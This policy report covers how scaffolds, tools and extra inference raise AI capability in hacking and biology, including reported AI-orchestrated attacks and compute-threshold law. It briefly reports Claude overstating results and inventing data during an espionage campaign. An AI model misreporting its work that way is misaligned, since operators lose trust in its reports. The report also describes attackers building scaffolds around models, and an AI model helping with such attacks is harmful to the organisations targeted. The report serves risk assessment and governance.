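Hacking tests don't support a single percentage for the share of capability that comes from recombination. In AISI's results, which are the best controlled, a twentyfold increase in budget can add about as much capability as a year of new models did at the earlier pace. That gain comes from more inference, which counts only loosely as recombination. The evidence on scaffolds is weaker because most of it comes from companies that sell them. No published test discussed here compared several models in several scaffolds at several budgets on the same hacking tasks.

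How much a scaffold contributes also depends on the type of work. Searching code for familiar kinds of flaw divides easily into small pieces, and cheap models can cover all of them, so a good system can make up for much of a model's missing ability. Carrying out long attacks and building working exploits seem to depend more on the base model. A scaffold can organise a 32-step attack, but it can't complete a step that the model fails on every attempt.

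This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can build into a new system and whose safeguards users can often remove. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the best of them trailed leading closed models by four to seven months. At one doubling of task length every 4.7 months, that lag is a 1.8- to 2.8-fold difference. A twentyfold larger budget gave a recent model a 6-fold gain, so an attacker using an open-weight model with more tokens could in principle outperform a closed model on a small budget.

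Results from the simulated company network suggest that this won't always work. With 100 million tokens, which cost about $46, the open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI made no special effort to get the best from GLM-5.2, so it might have got further with a better scaffold. For now, recombination seems to matter most for giving more people existing hacking abilities at lower cost, while the hardest attacks still depend heavily on new base models.

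## Tests in biology and chemistry

Hacking tests are easy to score because a computer can check the result. In biology and chemistry, someone usually has to make a substance and measure it, so experiments are slower and far less common.

The systems also combine more kinds of parts. A general language model plans the work and writes code. Specialised models predict how proteins fold or propose new molecules, and databases supply known sequences and structures. Laboratory equipment, which some companies rent out for remote use, then carries out the experiment. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, attributes the risk to combining AI models, biological data and manufacturing, each of which is useful on its own.

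*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes two dangers. Combined systems could let less skilled people use existing biological capabilities, or could help experts create something more harmful than they could before. Most of the published experiments concern the first danger.

### Coscientist

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes an early demonstration in chemistry, a scaffold called Coscientist that let GPT-4 search the web, run code, read equipment manuals and control laboratory robots. The team tested Coscientist's modules separately and then together, according to NSF's *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*.

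Web search improved GPT-4's written plans for making some, but not all, of seven common compounds. With search, GPT-4 got full marks in every trial for four compounds, including aspirin, and was the only system to reach a pass mark for ibuprofen. On the other two, it did worse than some models without search.

Access to the manuals made a clearer difference. One piece of the robot's equipment had come out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model couldn't have learned its commands in training. Coscientist first wrote a program with a wrong command name, then looked up the manual, corrected the program and ran it. Chemical analysis confirmed the products of both reactions the team had requested. A person moved the sample plates by hand, but no human made decisions during the experiment.

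GPT-4 planned these reactions and the robot carried them out, so the combined system did something neither part could have done alone. However, the reactions were already well known to chemists, and the system needed a hint to solve a simple puzzle about identifying coloured liquids.

### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a later, much larger project in which the company connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins without living cells, a common technique in research and medicine. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, the robots ran them, and the results went back to the model for the next round.

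In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report testing 29,527 different mixtures over six months, or about 160 a day (OpenAI's page gives more than 36,000). After six rounds, the best mixture made a harmless fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Such automation loosens the limit on testing that is central to Weitzman's growth model.

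The source of the gain is harder to identify because several things changed in the fourth round, when performance jumped. GPT-5 had internet access, a computer and data analysis software for the first time, but it also received the paper describing the previous record and more detailed data from the laboratory, and the team had improved two of the main biological ingredients. Before seeing the paper, GPT-5 had suggested several ingredients that were important to the earlier record, so some of the useful knowledge was in the base model.

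The comparison with a published record doesn't show how well experts or a conventional optimisation program would have done with the same robots. People still prepared and loaded the materials, and OpenAI notes that the result covers one protein and one production system.

### Agents that operate biological models

Language models can also run specialised biological models, which normally take expertise to use. In *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design*, language-model agents with roles such as biologist, programmer and critic decided how to connect existing protein models and built a pipeline from them. The pipeline produced 92 designs for nanobodies, small antibody fragments that can be used in medicine. In laboratory tests, some of them bound to newer virus variants that the original nanobodies did not bind to.

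The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability more systematically with seven leading models. Many scored about 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when they had to choose tools for a realistic research scenario. Closed models often refused the scenario questions, but models that answered nearly all of them also did worse, so refusals don't explain the whole drop.

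Lee and colleagues then had agents operate two biological tools. The agents could often complete the work, but most were inconsistent, and many failures came from mishandled data rather than a lack of biological knowledge. Adding biological detail to the prompt didn't reliably help. A better scaffold might prevent some of these errors, but the study doesn't show how much that would help an agent with a dangerous task.

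In *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, compared AI agents with biologists who had doctorates and coding experience. The leading agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but their results were more mixed on tasks that required biological creativity. The tasks were separate and computer-based, so the results don't show that an agent could complete a whole project.

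### Small models with specialised abilities

The specialised models in such systems need far less training compute than the language models that operate them. Epoch AI compiled a database of 1,196 AI models used in biology. It could estimate training compute for some of the biological models, and these estimates ranged from about 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest biology-specific training runs used about a hundredth of the compute used for leading language models.

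Connecting a language model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a protein model trained with 10²² FLOP would raise the total training compute by only 0.05%, whether the protein model adds nothing or supplies an ability that the language model lacks entirely. Even a rule that added up the training compute of every component would therefore treat the combined system almost the same as the language model alone.

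More compute doesn't necessarily make a biological model more useful. Epoch AI considers data quality and availability a tighter limit on progress in this field than compute. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built tools still beat large biological models on specific tasks, such as predicting how active a gene will be. Fine-tuning may close that gap.

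Recombination is already common among biological AI models. About one in five of those in Epoch AI's database is a fine-tuned version of another model, and 58 build on a single family of protein models. Only 1.4% of the biological models have any documented safeguards, compared with 95% of leading language models. The low figure isn't alarming in itself, because many biological tools pose little risk, but it means that protection often depends on the language model's refusals or on controls outside the AI system.

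### Novices in the laboratory

A benchmark can't show whether an untrained person would succeed in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this at the research organisation Active Site. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, while earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work had involved ten or fewer.

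Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks.

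Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without. The language-model group also succeeded at this about six days sooner on average.

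The trial was too small to reliably detect a substantial benefit from language models on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The team therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis it had not planned in advance. It estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is consistent with no benefit, but a very large benefit is unlikely for these users and models. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so the models may have helped people get further without helping them finish.

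These models are now well over a year old. Most were available when the trial began in June 2025, but GPT-5 became available only in August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues caution that their estimate may not apply when people add scaffolds or tools that automate laboratory work. The trial therefore measures what a general language model adds to internet access, and provides little evidence about the effect of recombination.

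GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating such trials every six months and designing new ones for experts. Finding a larger benefit from AI could change risk estimates considerably. In a companion study, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of a fivefold benefit with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The doubling is their judgement, since nobody has measured the relationship.

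### Why benchmark scores are so much higher

Before the trial, language models had already done very well on written tests. Working alone, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Novices also do much better with AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold.

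| Trial and measure | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, all three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Computer-based trial, overall accuracy | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Computer-based trial, virology troubleshooting score | 5.1% | 27.7% |

Part of the difference comes from how a test presents a problem. An expert who writes a troubleshooting question has already noticed what matters and described it in technical terms, while a novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to ask, and judge whether the answer makes sense. In the Active Site trial, people with language models asked for materials sooner than those without them, but the two groups were about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

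Physical skill is another likely reason. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Two fifths of the language-model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, so they missed some of the available help. But people who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

But physical skill can't explain the whole pattern. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on careful handling. They helped less with assembling DNA, partly because they often made mistakes in analysing sequences, which is done on a computer. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems specialised for biology make fewer of these mistakes. Combining a language model with better tools could therefore narrow the gap between benchmarks and laboratory results, even if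 users' manual skills stayed the same.

To measure that effect, researchers could give harmless tasks to three groups of novices. The first group would have a plain language model, the second would have the same model with specialised tools, and the third would also have an automated laboratory. The difference between the first two groups would show how much the tools help, and the difference between the second and third would show how much manual work had limited the novices.

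### Skill, materials and access to equipment

Participants in the Active Site trial had some advantages over a real attacker. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they worked on separate tasks instead of a complete project. But they had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask an expert. GovAI concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

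Automation could reduce the need for manual skill. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper, argues that current agents are good at organising structured work but still struggle with handling materials, ambiguous physical results and open-ended troubleshooting. The paper therefore treats well-funded groups that can pair agents with automated equipment as a greater concern than novices with chatbots. The Ginkgo project fits this argument because GPT-5 could run thousands of experiments only in a laboratory that specialists had built and kept supplied.

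Progress on design doesn't remove these limits, because making a working biological product takes more than a coherent design. ThinkTankWeekly's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) describes a RAND study that tested eight language-model agents on work that connects a digital DNA design to laboratory equipment. All eight produced coherent designs in some attempts, but their performance varied.

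Many people would also have to buy materials or laboratory services from a company, which can check the order and the customer. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that screening of DNA orders is uneven across the industry and may become less effective as AI-generated designs improve. These limits would weaken if automated laboratories became cheap and widely available without checks on their users, or if robots took over the preparation that people still do. Better visual guidance could also help novices with the remaining manual work.

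### Restricted data

Public tests also omit the restricted data behind what Goemans and colleagues call asset gain. Such data could matter especially in biology if Epoch AI is right that data limit progress there more than compute does. Some developers already exclude risky data from training, but this protects less against someone who has obtained the data elsewhere.

A developer can't measure how much its model would gain from information the developer isn't allowed to see. A government that holds the information could run the test, but might be unable to publish the result. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities on such tests, though restricted assets differ so much that testing one may reveal little about another.

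Researchers could get a rough idea of how much classified data would help an AI system by keeping a useful but harmless dataset secret, then testing the same system without it and with it. The Ginkgo project came close to this when it gave GPT-5 new data and a recent paper, but it changed too many other things at once to isolate their effect. Even a well-controlled experiment would not show how much a particular classified dataset would help.

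A low score on a public test therefore doesn't rule out that a system could be dangerous when used by someone with better data. Relatively few actors have such data, mainly governments and organisations with access to government secrets. But they are also more likely to have the trained staff and laboratories that the novices in the Active Site trial lacked.

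## Reported attacks that used existing models and tools

Reports of real attacks show what people outside laboratories have built from existing models and tools. A good report can establish that an attack happened and which models and tools were used, but not how common such attacks are or what the same attackers would have achieved without AI.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public list of 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly may have. Miessler (2026) introduces it in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*. The yearly count rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 by mid-November 2026. The AI itself carried out attack work in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. The list includes only attacks that someone noticed and wrote up, so part of the rise may come from more people looking. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 cases.

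The most detailed reports come from the companies whose models the attackers used. These companies have the best evidence because they can see what the attackers asked for and which tools the model called. But each company sees mainly what happens on its own service, chooses which cases to publish, and has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant and making its models seem powerful.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

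Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. It attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group but doesn't include the evidence for this.

The operators built a framework around Claude Code, an existing coding agent, and connected it to network scanners, password crackers and other open-source programs that security testers already use. Their own software mainly joined these parts and kept track of progress between sessions. Anthropic concluded that hacking capabilities increasingly come from "orchestration of commodity resources rather than technical innovation".

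The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and deciding which data to take.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of its requests. In one example from the report, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The estimate doesn't appear to include the work of building the framework. It also doesn't measure how much the few human decisions mattered, and the operation might have failed without them.

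Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some outside researchers were sceptical. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than other users do. The report also contains no technical indicators, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other companies could have used to search their own records for the same activity.

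Beaumont's point fits the idea of recombination, because a campaign that used only familiar tools could still give its operators a new capability. Tentler's doubt is harder to settle because outsiders can't examine the activity logs behind the 80% to 90% estimate.

To find out what set this group apart, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic compared 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. The espionage group used 30 catalogued hacking techniques. The median account used 16, but several that the company rated low-risk used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group's scaffold made it unusually dangerous. This is plausible, but it rests largely on one case and on a risk score that Anthropic designed. The group was also well resourced, which could explain part of its success.

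### The extortion campaign disclosed in August 2025

Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for it. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the campaign affected at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

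According to OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that one person could now do what might once have required a team and that Claude had executed the operation "end-to-end". In November, Anthropic wrote that people had still been very much involved in directing the earlier attacks. Both descriptions could be true if the AI carried out every stage under close direction, but they give different impressions of how much the criminal contributed.

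### Hacking cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, which the company chose because they were notable rather than typical. In one, a French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. The activist used a publicly available hacking scaffold and ran the whole campaign on stolen access keys, paying nothing for computing. With Claude's help, the activist also exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and built a search engine for looking up people in stolen data.

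In another case, Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. One of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. The operators weren't novices, since one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents modified the group's own malicious software whenever security products detected it. Microsoft had reported some of the group's methods in July, so this case doesn't rest entirely on Anthropic's account.

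Criminals also used AI to attack many victims quickly. A suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Over about four days, another criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in an unsuccessful attempt to access an unreleased Claude model.

Several cases from other sources involve a single operator:

- A hacker allegedly used an existing agent platform called Cairn to break into the websites of more than 100 companies. Researchers put the cost at about $5,000, or less than $50 per company, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026).
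- A novice breached 14 companies with Claude and Codex, as Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports. The novice also left serious gaps in the work.
- One person used 12 agents to target organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services, according to Acronis' *BOSSAI*.

Google's reports show how quickly automation advanced during the year. In May, Google announced that it had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The company may have stopped the exploit before the attacker could use it widely, according to its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. In September, Google described agents that had planned, built and run a large campaign to steal login details in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all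 threat actors are using AI*. Google had still not seen attackers automate an operation from start to finish by then, CyberInsider reports.

In November, a new edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a fully automated AI cyberattack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system behind it, which Google named "exploit_agent". The system connected several agents to both leading models and models running on local computers. It found flaws in widely used software, wrote attacks and launched them without human involvement. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites.

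Automation made the attack fast, but it also left many traces that made the attack easy to notice. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, repaired two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them.

### Weapons and biology

In the clearest case of someone training a model, Anthropic found that a small Russian freelance team had used Claude to write software for armed drones and had trained an image classifier on footage of combat in Ukraine. The system's design allowed it to select and attack targets, including people, without human approval. The team tested parts of it on real hardware, but Anthropic doesn't report any use in combat. Training an image classifier usually takes far less computation than training a leading language model.

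Anthropic also described five biology cases, none of them an attack. They involved working scientists, whom the company doesn't accuse of intending harm. One researcher planned risky experiments on bird flu but used only Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged to have provided mainly clerical help. Another used Claude to build a system for designing new versions of venom molecules. The stated purpose was medical, but the system could also produce harmful compounds. These cases show interest in combining language models with biological research, but they don't show that anyone has produced a weapon this way.

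### What was new in each case

The table covers the hacking cases whose parts are best documented. "None reported" means the published account mentions no training or fine-tuning, though there may have been some.

| Case | Was any model trained or fine-tuned? | Which part was new? | Would an earlier model have sufficed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, disclosed August 2025 | None reported | Unknown, beyond the use of an existing coding agent | Unknown |
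| Chinese espionage, disclosed November 2025 | None reported | Software joining Claude Code to existing tools | Unknown |
| Lone activist, 2026 | None reported | A WordPress exploit and a search engine for stolen data | Unknown, but the strongest models weren't needed |
| Operators including Chinese students, 2026 | None reported | Automated workflows, and possible new flaws that they found | Unknown, but the strongest models weren't needed |
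| Russian espionage, 2026 | None reported | Custom malicious software and workflows to maintain it | Unknown, but the strongest models weren't needed |
| Hacker using Cairn, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown, but the platform already existed | Unknown |
| Fully automated attack, November 2026 | Unknown | The exploit_agent system | Unknown |

The second column supports the view that attackers can gain capability without a large training run. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that some criminal services that claimed to have their own models actually ran on commercial models and open-source tools.

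Most entries in the last column are unknown because nobody has published a test of the same attack system with an older model. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, so the attackers in its report succeeded with weaker ones. They may still have wanted the stronger models, which have tighter safeguards and, for Mythos, restricted access. But the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that much older models would have lost track during long operations. Investigators who recover an attacker's scaffold could test this directly by running it with several generations of models on a copy of a network.

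### Who can build these systems, and how fast they spread

The builders include state espionage groups, criminals, students and people working alone. Anthropic writes that intent, rather than sophistication, is now the main difference between state-sponsored and smaller groups, but its own cases don't fully support this. The Russian group had custom software, many kinds of access and a long list of government targets, while the activist mostly attacked political organisations' websites and suppliers. Several of the most serious break-ins in the report also came from operations that a person directed at every step. The cases show that one person can now attack many organisations at once, but they don't show that everyone can attack equally well.

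Public scaffolds make such attacks easier. Miessler counts 154 open-source scaffolds built for offensive hacking. Otto reports that Google saw two of them, Cairn and PentAGI, in activity aimed at a US aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (October 2026) advises companies on defending against intruders who use such scaffolds.

Withdrawing a scaffold after its release seems to do little to stop its spread. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and that 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after the code had disappeared from GitHub. People clearly kept installing the program after its removal, though a control panel isn't an attack and one operator may run several.

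In October, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reported that attackers had used CyberStrikeAI. The company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version in November, but independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

By September 2026, ten months after the espionage report, Anthropic had found every class of attacker it investigated using the same method. Some attackers may have copied it, and others may have developed it independently, because connecting a coding agent to standard security tools is a fairly obvious step. Either way, defenders had less than a year between the first detailed public account of the method and its widespread use.

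A company that runs a model on its own servers can ban attackers, although they often return using stolen keys or new accounts. It can't stop them from using models that they run on their own computers. The operators of exploit_agent ran models this way for part of their system.

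## What compute thresholds count and what they leave out

The main laws on advanced AI models put most duties on the developer that trains a model and far fewer on people who later add tools or scaffolds. Lawmakers decide which developers the rules cover by using a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model needs closer scrutiny.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

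Some legal duties begin before a model exists, when nobody can test what it can do. By then, however, the developer has already reserved the chips and knows roughly how much computation it will use. For many large language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

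Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doubling the data would raise this to 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the European Union's main threshold of 10²⁵. A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Based on the guidelines' figures, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%.

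*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* says that more training compute generally makes a model more capable, and that others can verify the amount of compute once training is finished. Training a leading model also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies. The article recommends using the threshold only as a first filter, partly because fine-tuning and similar enhancements can raise capability with far less compute than pre-training.

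EU lawmakers were also cautious about using compute to measure capability. *Recital 111* of the AI Act, which explains the Act's compute threshold, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do.

### The European threshold

The AI Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider, usually the developer, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models don't have to supply most of the documentation.

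The second level covers models with "systemic risk", which can include risks to public health and security. Under *Article 51*, a model reaches this level if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can consider the model's autonomy, number of users and access to tools when deciding.

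Designation is therefore the clearest way for the Act to take account of recombination. But the Commission designates models, so it can't designate a scaffold or a group of agents apart from a model. Models are also compared with the most advanced ones, so the standard rises as those improve. If new tools let an older open-weight model do something dangerous that leading models could do two years ago, that model might still fall short of today's leading models.

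A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, even if training is still under way. The provider can argue that the model is exceptional and doesn't pose systemic risk, but it can't base that argument on safeguards.

The amendments of 2026 left the threshold in the consolidated text of Article 51 at 10²⁵ FLOP, although the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the figure as under review. The amending regulation of 8 July, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed many duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that depends on what a system is for.

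The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Enforcement is at an early stage. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. In an open letter that the newsletter also describes, civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including compute figures.

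### Thresholds in the United States

The first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

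The lower figure reflected how little compute is used to train biological models. Epoch AI's estimates for such models reach only about 10²⁴ FLOP, so the general threshold would have missed all of them, while a threshold of 10²³ FLOP would have covered the largest.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following in 2027, according to the National Law Review. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send risk assessments to the state, and report critical safety incidents. The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, an encyclopaedia article,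 notes that the law also covers unreleased models.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar purpose. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost of over $5 million. Neither California's law nor the AI Act explicitly covers such distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law and start its duties on 1 January 2027.

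Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as acting where the federal government has not. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

### What goes into the total

The two laws in force both count compute used for pre-training and for fine-tuning by the original developer, but the European rules are much more detailed about other compute. California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

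| Computation used for | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Further training by the original developer | Counts, even after release | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including data the developer discards | The definition doesn't mention it |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Doesn't count | The definition doesn't mention it |
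| Training models whose weights the developer merges | Counts | The definition doesn't mention it |
| Fine-tuning by another company | Matters only above a third of the original compute | Appears to count, along with the original run |
| Running the finished model, with or without tools | Doesn't count | Doesn't appear to count |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model generates. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the computation for all 100. It doesn't count the computation used to generate publicly available data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from the rest of the internet. It also leaves out the computation used for safety tests and failed experiments.

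Distillation can keep a capable model well below the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a student model on outputs from a teacher that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and another 10²² FLOP to generate those outputs. The student's total is 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of the European threshold. Counting the teacher's training would raise the total to about ten times the threshold.

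If a developer merges two separately trained models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each by averaging their weights, the guidelines count the result as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the averaging takes almost no computation. The guidelines don't explain how to count shared pre-training when both models were built from the same original model.

Under a separate rule, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the model has systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100 chips would take about 78 days to do that much computation.

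The European Commission reasons that the original provider can't foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. It therefore seems to assume that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below the limit. Even the large run that Davidson and colleagues describe, which fine-tunes a model on mathematics and science papers, would fall well below it.

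The one-third rule can leave a model with no provider responsible for its systemic risk, even when its total training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. For example, one company might train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another might fine-tune it with 2 × 10²⁴. Together they would use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the first company would be below the threshold and the second would use only 22% of the original compute. Unless the Commission designates the model or finds that it matches the most advanced ones, neither company appears to have systemic-risk duties.

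California's definition counts compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so it may avoid this gap for models above its higher threshold. But the wording makes it unclear whether a company that slightly fine-tunes someone else's covered model has itself "trained" a covered model.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with this more directly. It treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Versions with less fine-tuning, or with other changes, counted as derivatives of the original, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an early version of the bill defined "post-training modification" as changing a model's capabilities "by any means". That definition would have covered much of what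 counts as recombination.

### Duties that reach beyond the bare model

Tools and scaffolds don't count toward a compute threshold, but they can affect what a developer must do once its model reaches one. Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from the "use" of a model as well as from its development and sale. The Commission expects them to do this continuously throughout the model's life.

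The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks providers to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, for instance by adjusting the inference compute, scaffold and tools. It also asks that tests match how the provider expects people to use the model. These choices could change the results considerably, as the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests with larger inference budgets showed.

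Under the code, providers should also monitor their models after release and update their risk assessments when capabilities change significantly. New tools or more inference compute could require an update. But a provider can test only with scaffolds it has or can anticipate, and it will see much less of how people use an open-weight model on their own computers.

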